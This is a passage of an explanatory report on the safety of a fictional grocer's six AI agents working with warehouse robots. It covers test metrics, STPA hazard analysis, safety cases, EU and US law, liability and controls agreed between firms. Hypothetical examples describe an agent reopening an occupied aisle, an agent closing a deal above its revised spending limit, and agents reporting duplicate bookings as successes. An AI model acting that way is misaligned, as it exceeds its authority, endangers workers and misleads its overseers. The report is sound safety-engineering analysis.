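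Even a good result on one of these tests is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four tests and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models' safety in the same order. They also found that 24 of the 40 tests they examined measured safety without measuring useful work. On a test that counted double-bookings but not sales, an agent that never sold a delivery slot would get a perfect score.

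Other studies from 2026 are closer to the grocer's problem. CoAgent's tests used pairs of agents with conflicting tasks, while Srinivasan et al. and Paliskara et al. tested larger teams with shared work or resources. None combined bookings, stock and moving robots, so the grocer can borrow their methods but has to build the combined test itself.

### What to record

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
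|---|---|---|
| Double bookings | Compare confirmed orders with van places, per 10,000 bookings | Agents may report a duplicate as a success |
| Near misses | Count rejected bookings for full slots and protective stops for people or robots | A faulty scanner makes the number fall |
| Deadlock time | Add up the minutes each robot spends in a group where all wait for each other | It misses livelock, so also count tasks open for more than ten minutes |
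| Recovery time | Measure from the start of a fault until the late orders are cleared | It looks short if the clock stops when the robots restart |
| Human corrections | Count every booking that staff repair and every robot they move | Busy staff may not record them |

Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. If protective stops at one crossing double in a week, the grocer can change the route before anyone gets hurt. But some near misses are normal. The gatekeeper is expected to reject many bookings when popular slots open, so the grocer should compare the number of rejections with the demand at that hour.

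The grocer should also ask a sample of shoppers whether they got what they wanted, and record their answers, because customers can disagree with an automatic check. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the check tested whether the database ended in the expected state. Customers judged 33% of the conversations that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful.

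Every log entry needs the time from a shared clock, the agent's identity and model version, and the version of each record it read. Without these details, engineers can see that two agents sold the same place but can't reconstruct how. The agent's own explanation can't replace these details because, as Reid and colleagues point out, it may not reflect what produced the action.

More alarms don't necessarily help. During the October outage, one of Amazon's alarms pointed directly to the cause, but it was among hundreds, and Howard said the team needed 15 minutes to find it. The grocer should put the few measures that can trigger a rollback on a separate screen and test whether the night shift notices when one of them changes.

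## Deciding whether the agents may run side by side

Tests can show how often known faults occur, but the grocer in our invented example also has to work out which faults to look for. This is done through a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Its results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone with the authority to refuse then decides whether the six agents may run together.

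### Looking for unsafe commands

Traditional hazard analysis looks for parts of a system that might break, but *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) points out that accidents also happen when every part works. For example, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The movement of ferries carrying the cars set off the devices, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had cleared the decks.

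Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw a diagram showing every controller, human or software, with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. A controller can follow a correct rule and still cause an accident if its information is wrong. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose computer switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground because it had wrongly registered a landing.

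*RL-STPA* (2026) lists five steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control diagram, identify unsafe commands, work out why each might occur, and write requirements to prevent them. To find unsafe commands, they ask whether a command could be missing, wrong, mistimed or ended at the wrong moment. At the grocer, technicians book an aisle before working in it, and the booking keeps robots out:

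| Problem with the command to keep robots out | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Missing | A technician books aisle 14, but it stays open to robots |
| Wrong | The system closes the aisle while a robot with a smoking battery is trying to leave |
| Mistimed | The aisle closes only after the technician has walked in |
| Ended at the wrong moment | The aisle reopens while the technician is still inside |

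### A technician in aisle 14

Suppose a technician books aisle 14 for 30 minutes to recover a stalled robot. After 15 minutes the robot comes back online. The restocking agent concludes that the repair is over and releases the booking. The robot-dispatch agent sees an open aisle and several late refills, and sends in three robots. The technician is still there, standing behind a shelf post with one arm stretched across the aisle above the robots' scanner beams, and the first robot's load hits the arm.

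No component failed. The restocking agent had permission to release bookings for finished work, the dispatch agent used only an open aisle, and the scanner detected nothing at the height it scans.

STPA describes an unsafe command in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the circumstances and the hazard. In this case, the restocking agent ends the closure of aisle 14 too soon, while a technician is inside, which exposes the technician to moving robots. Analysts assume the worst case, so the command counts as unsafe even though the technician might hear the robot and step back.

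The next step is to ask why the agent might treat an aisle as empty while someone is still in it. It may take "robot online" as proof that the person has left, or the booking may run out before they leave. If two technicians share a booking, the first to leave may sign out for both. The agent may also misread a note such as "first one done". The dispatch agent won't catch the mistake if it assumes that another agent has checked the aisle.

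People make similar mistakes. Leveson and Thomas analyse lockout, the practice of cutting a machine's power and locking the switch before working on it. In one of their scenarios, a worker leaves the power on, believing a colleague has cut it. They cite a study in which the United Auto Workers attributed 83 of 414 deaths among its members between 1973 and 1995 to inadequate lockout procedures.

A language model has no rules that engineers can read to find out when it would reopen an aisle, as they could with a conventional controller's code. *RL-STPA* argues that analysts have to reinterpret the method's steps for trained neural networks. The grocer's simplest approach is to assume that an agent will eventually issue every command it is permitted to, at the worst possible time.

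### Requirements with named owners

Analysts can derive a basic safety rule by inverting the hazard, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains. The hazard is a moving robot in an aisle with a person, so the rule is that no robot may move in an aisle where a person might be. The grocer could enforce this with a panel of keys at each aisle entrance:

| Requirement | What enforces it | Owner |
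|---|---|---|
| No agent can end a closure, and closures never expire | Permissions in the warehouse management system | Warehouse systems manager |
| A person enters only after the robots inside have left or lost drive power | A panel that releases keys only then | Head of robotics |
| The aisle stays closed until every key is back | Wiring that keeps the robots' entry signal off | Safety engineer |
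| A robot without the entry signal stays out | The robot's safety controller | Robot maintenance manager |
| If a key is overdue, someone finds its holder before reopening the aisle | An alarm and a written procedure | Shift supervisor |

A hold on a delivery slot should expire if the shopper disappears, but an aisle should stay closed if the technician working there disappears, because the technician may be injured. The drawback is that if a technician goes home with a key, the aisle stays closed until someone confirms that it is empty.

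Each row should name a person as well as a job title, and that person needs the power to act. Reid and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents be able to stop them, withdraw their tools and switch to manual work.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn such requirements into rules that software can enforce. The researchers used STPA on a calendar agent that might reveal a medical appointment when it emails colleagues about a rescheduled meeting. Their rules block some actions, require others, allow safe ones automatically and send uncertain ones to a person. At the grocer, software would block any agent from reopening an aisle but let every agent close one. When they checked a formal model of their design, private data leaked without the rules but not with them. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules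 on a working agent.

The analysis takes time. In one example from Leveson and Thomas, eight specialists and a facilitator spent about 300 hours over three weeks on an aircraft assembly process that used automated vehicles. They found that workers could turn off a vehicle's safety scanners without the next driver knowing. Leveson reports that STPA matched or beat older methods in every comparison and cost much less, but she developed it, so she isn't a neutral judge.

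### A short safety case

The grocer can now set out its argument about closed aisles:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No robot will drive into an aisle while someone holds a key to it, whatever the agents do |
| Argument | Robots need an entry signal, taking a key cuts the signal, and no agent can restore it |
| Evidence | Wiring inspections, tests of the robots' safety controllers, and 3,000 attempts by agents to reopen closed aisles with dummies inside |
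| Assumptions | Everyone who enters takes a key, nobody returns another person's key, and every entrance has a panel |
| Strongest counter-argument | People will step in for a few seconds without a key |

If no robot enters in the 3,000 attempts, the upper bound is one entry per 1,000 attempts. Suppose the warehouse closes aisles 6,000 times a year and agents try to reopen 1% of them too early. That makes 60 attempts a year and at most 0.06 entries, or about one every 17 years. The grocer shouldn't multiply this rate by the small chance that a scanner fails, because a working scanner can still miss an arm above its beam.

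The counter-argument is serious because none of this evidence covers a technician who rushes in to pick up a dropped tin. The grocer could fit each entrance with a gate that opens only with a key, and count how often people climb over it. If it can't make entry without a key rare, it should stop the robots near any aisle where people work. A faster panel would also help, since people are more likely to bypass equipment that slows them down.

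This case covers one hazard. The grocer needs similar arguments for blocked fire exits, unsafe food substitutions and other ways its system could injure someone.

### Changes that reopen the case

A new version of the language model might try to reopen aisles more often, so the grocer would have to measure the 1% figure again. The grocer wouldn't have to repeat the wiring inspections, because that part of the argument doesn't depend on how agents behave. This is a practical advantage of putting safety limits outside the agents.

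To add an agent, engineers would have to check its permissions, add its commands to the STPA table and test it with the other six. They should also reopen the case if a robot carries taller loads, an aisle gets a new entrance, night staff are cut or a near miss occurs that the analysis did not predict.

The case can become outdated even if the grocer changes nothing. Reid and colleagues describe a reservation agent that passes its tests alongside a few other agents but six months later competes with dozens for scarce slots. The grocer could set an expiry date for the case and review it earlier if the share of orders from customers' assistants doubles.

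A language model that helps write the analysis also needs checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to these tools and finds hazards such as attributing results to the wrong model version and issuing a report with unresolved errors. Each piece of evidence should therefore list the versions of the agents and robots it covers.

### The law in December 2026

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers machine safety, and the AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to an AI system's risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

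The amendment leaves AI in machines mainly to machinery law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap between that law and the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, concludes that a manufacturer in principle won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

| Binding rule | Application date | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
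| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive | Mainly makers of machines |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | Providers and users of these systems |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027; machinery now follows its own law | Mainly makers of these products |
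| US lockout rule and general safety duty | Already in force | Employers |

The grocer's slot and pricing agents probably aren't high-risk under the AI Act, but an agent that assigned work to staff based on their individual behaviour would be.

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess certain safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. It also covers the supervision of autonomous mobile machines. The draft of ISO 3691-4 excludes this supervision, so makers may not be able to rely on that standard alone. If a company modifies a machine in a way its maker did not foresee and this creates a new hazard, the company may have to take on the maker's duties. Separately, EU employers already have to assess risks to their staff.

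US federal workplace law has relied on general rules rather than one written for robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Under the lockout rule, they must also isolate a machine from its energy supply during servicing if it could start unexpectedly, and normally only the worker who attached a lock may remove it. Push buttons and similar controls don't count as isolation, so reserving an aisle in software wouldn't either. The lockout rule clearly applies to the robot under repair but may not apply to other robots that could drive into the aisle. The general duty probably covers those.

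Standards such as R15.08 and guidance such as the Gradient Institute's are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the United States, regulators can still use an industry standard as evidence that employers should have recognised a hazard.

### Responsibility for a wrong booking

Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* describes a hypothetical traveller who is flying to Rome and asks an agent for a hotel in Naples. The agent books a non-refundable room in Naples, Florida. The law firm explains that responsibility may depend on whom the agent was acting for, what authority it had and what the company led the customer to believe. A disclaimer that calls the agent "merely a tool" may not settle who is responsible.

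A company that uses AI still has its ordinary duties to consumers. The US Federal Trade Commission said in 2024 that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The same year, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

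Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts that software makes without a person reviewing them. It also lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. It's less clear how this rule applies when a shopper's own assistant makes the mistake.

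The grocer would usually be responsible for a double booking, since its system accepted both orders. If a shopper's assistant picks the wrong day, the shopper may have a claim against the assistant's provider instead. Morgan Lewis recommends that contracts cover duplicate bookings, outdated data and misunderstood instructions, and that companies keep records of the conversation and the confirmation. Contracts should also address the further costs of an error, because a refund won't cover a replacement room that costs three times as much.

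Injuries can fall under different rules, such as the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim without proving that the maker was negligent, but must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the price of a wasted hotel booking.

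### Controls that need another firm's agreement

The grocer can impose any rule it likes on its own six agents, but it has to negotiate with the suppliers whose agents deal with them. Reid and colleagues set out which controls fall on each side:

| Control | What the grocer can do alone | What needs agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Give each agent its own login and a named owner | A shared way to verify whom an agent represents |
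| Stop signal | Stop its agents and any others they have started | A signal that both firms' systems obey |
| Records | Log its own agents' actions | Signed logs that the firms can match and neither can secretly alter |
| Testing | Test against imitations of suppliers' agents | Joint tests with the real agents |
| Incidents | Keep an internal register | A duty to tell each other about failures |

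Agents that share a message format can still interpret the same message differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the record as 18 crates for 3 July. The contract therefore has to define units and date formats.

An agent's authority can also change during a negotiation. In another of their examples, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. The grocer can make its own software recheck the limit before each purchase. A cooling-off period would need the supplier's consent, and is less useful for perishable goods such as strawberries than for server hardware.

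A stop signal needs rules for work already under way. If the grocer halts orders because of a wrong stock count, the supplier has to know whether to turn back a lorry full of milk. The firms should also agree on who may send the signal, or one firm's faulty agent could stop work at both.

Firms that use the same model or booking software would benefit from sharing incident reports, because one firm's report could help another fix the same fault before it harms more customers. But companies fear that sharing will damage their reputations, so a contract could require the participating firms to keep the reports confidential.

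These agreements don't bind shoppers' assistants that arrive without identification. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents across the internet, and no operator can halt them across every platform. The grocer has to protect itself with narrow permissions, quotas and its gatekeeper. Reid and colleagues offer their controls as options but don't measure how well each works, so the grocer would have to test them.

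### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A safety case can look thorough without making anything safer. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades.

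Leveson and Thomas describe similar habits in engineering companies, where project risk analysis becomes a "check the box" activity. Managers give it to inexperienced engineers and don't fund the fixes. People also tend to accept evidence that supports what they already believe, which is especially dangerous when their job is to argue that a system is safe.

Without a safety case, the grocer would make the same assumptions, but nobody would have written them down for others to challenge. STPA also helps because analysts start by asking how the system could hurt someone. However, a team can still fill in the forms for either one carelessly.

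The grocer can make this harder by paying someone outside the project to argue against release. It can also put a few deliberate errors in a draft, such as a missing aisle entrance, and count how many the reviewers find. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar test for people who review agents' work. Every assumption should have a measurement and a limit beyond which permission to operate is suspended. For example, if more than two people a month enter an aisle without a key, the robots nearby stop until the grocer has fixed the problem.

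### Refuse, limit or allow

Reid and colleagues report that many agent projects never get past the trial stage because risk assessors can't list everything a general-purpose agent might do. The usual solution is to restrict the agent until they can. Another option is to extend its authority gradually, as with an apprentice, although nobody can hold an agent accountable for its actions. The grocer could reasonably do this with the pricing agent, but any command that could put a robot near a person needs strict limits from the start.

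| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Refuse | An agent's command could seriously injure someone and nothing outside the agents would block it, or nobody on duty has the authority and means to stop the agents safely |
| Limit | Independent controls protect people, but the grocer has little evidence about how the agents affect each other, or an assumption holds only in part of the warehouse |
| Allow | The safety requirements have passed tests with all six agents running, staff can handle a fleet-wide stop, someone is monitoring every assumption, and any remaining losses are ones the grocer can afford and put right |

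Good results in one row can't make up for a reason to refuse. If the restocking agent can still reopen an occupied aisle, the warehouse is unsafe no matter how many bookings are correct. Doshi and colleagues also accept that some high-stakes settings call for very limited autonomy or no agents at all.

The site director should make the decision, and the safety manager should be able to veto it. Neither should earn a bonus for launching on time. The written permission should state which agents, robots, areas and hours it covers, and when it expires.

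Suppose the grocer hasn't installed the key panels yet. It shouldn't let robots move near technicians, but it doesn't have to shut everything down. It could stop the whole floor whenever someone enters an aisle, but 20 half-hour visits would take up 10 hours of a 20-hour day. If fences with locked gates divided the floor into ten equal areas, the grocer could cut drive power only in the area where the technician is working and let the agents keep running everywhere else. It would then lose the equivalent of one hour of the whole fleet's work to the same visits.
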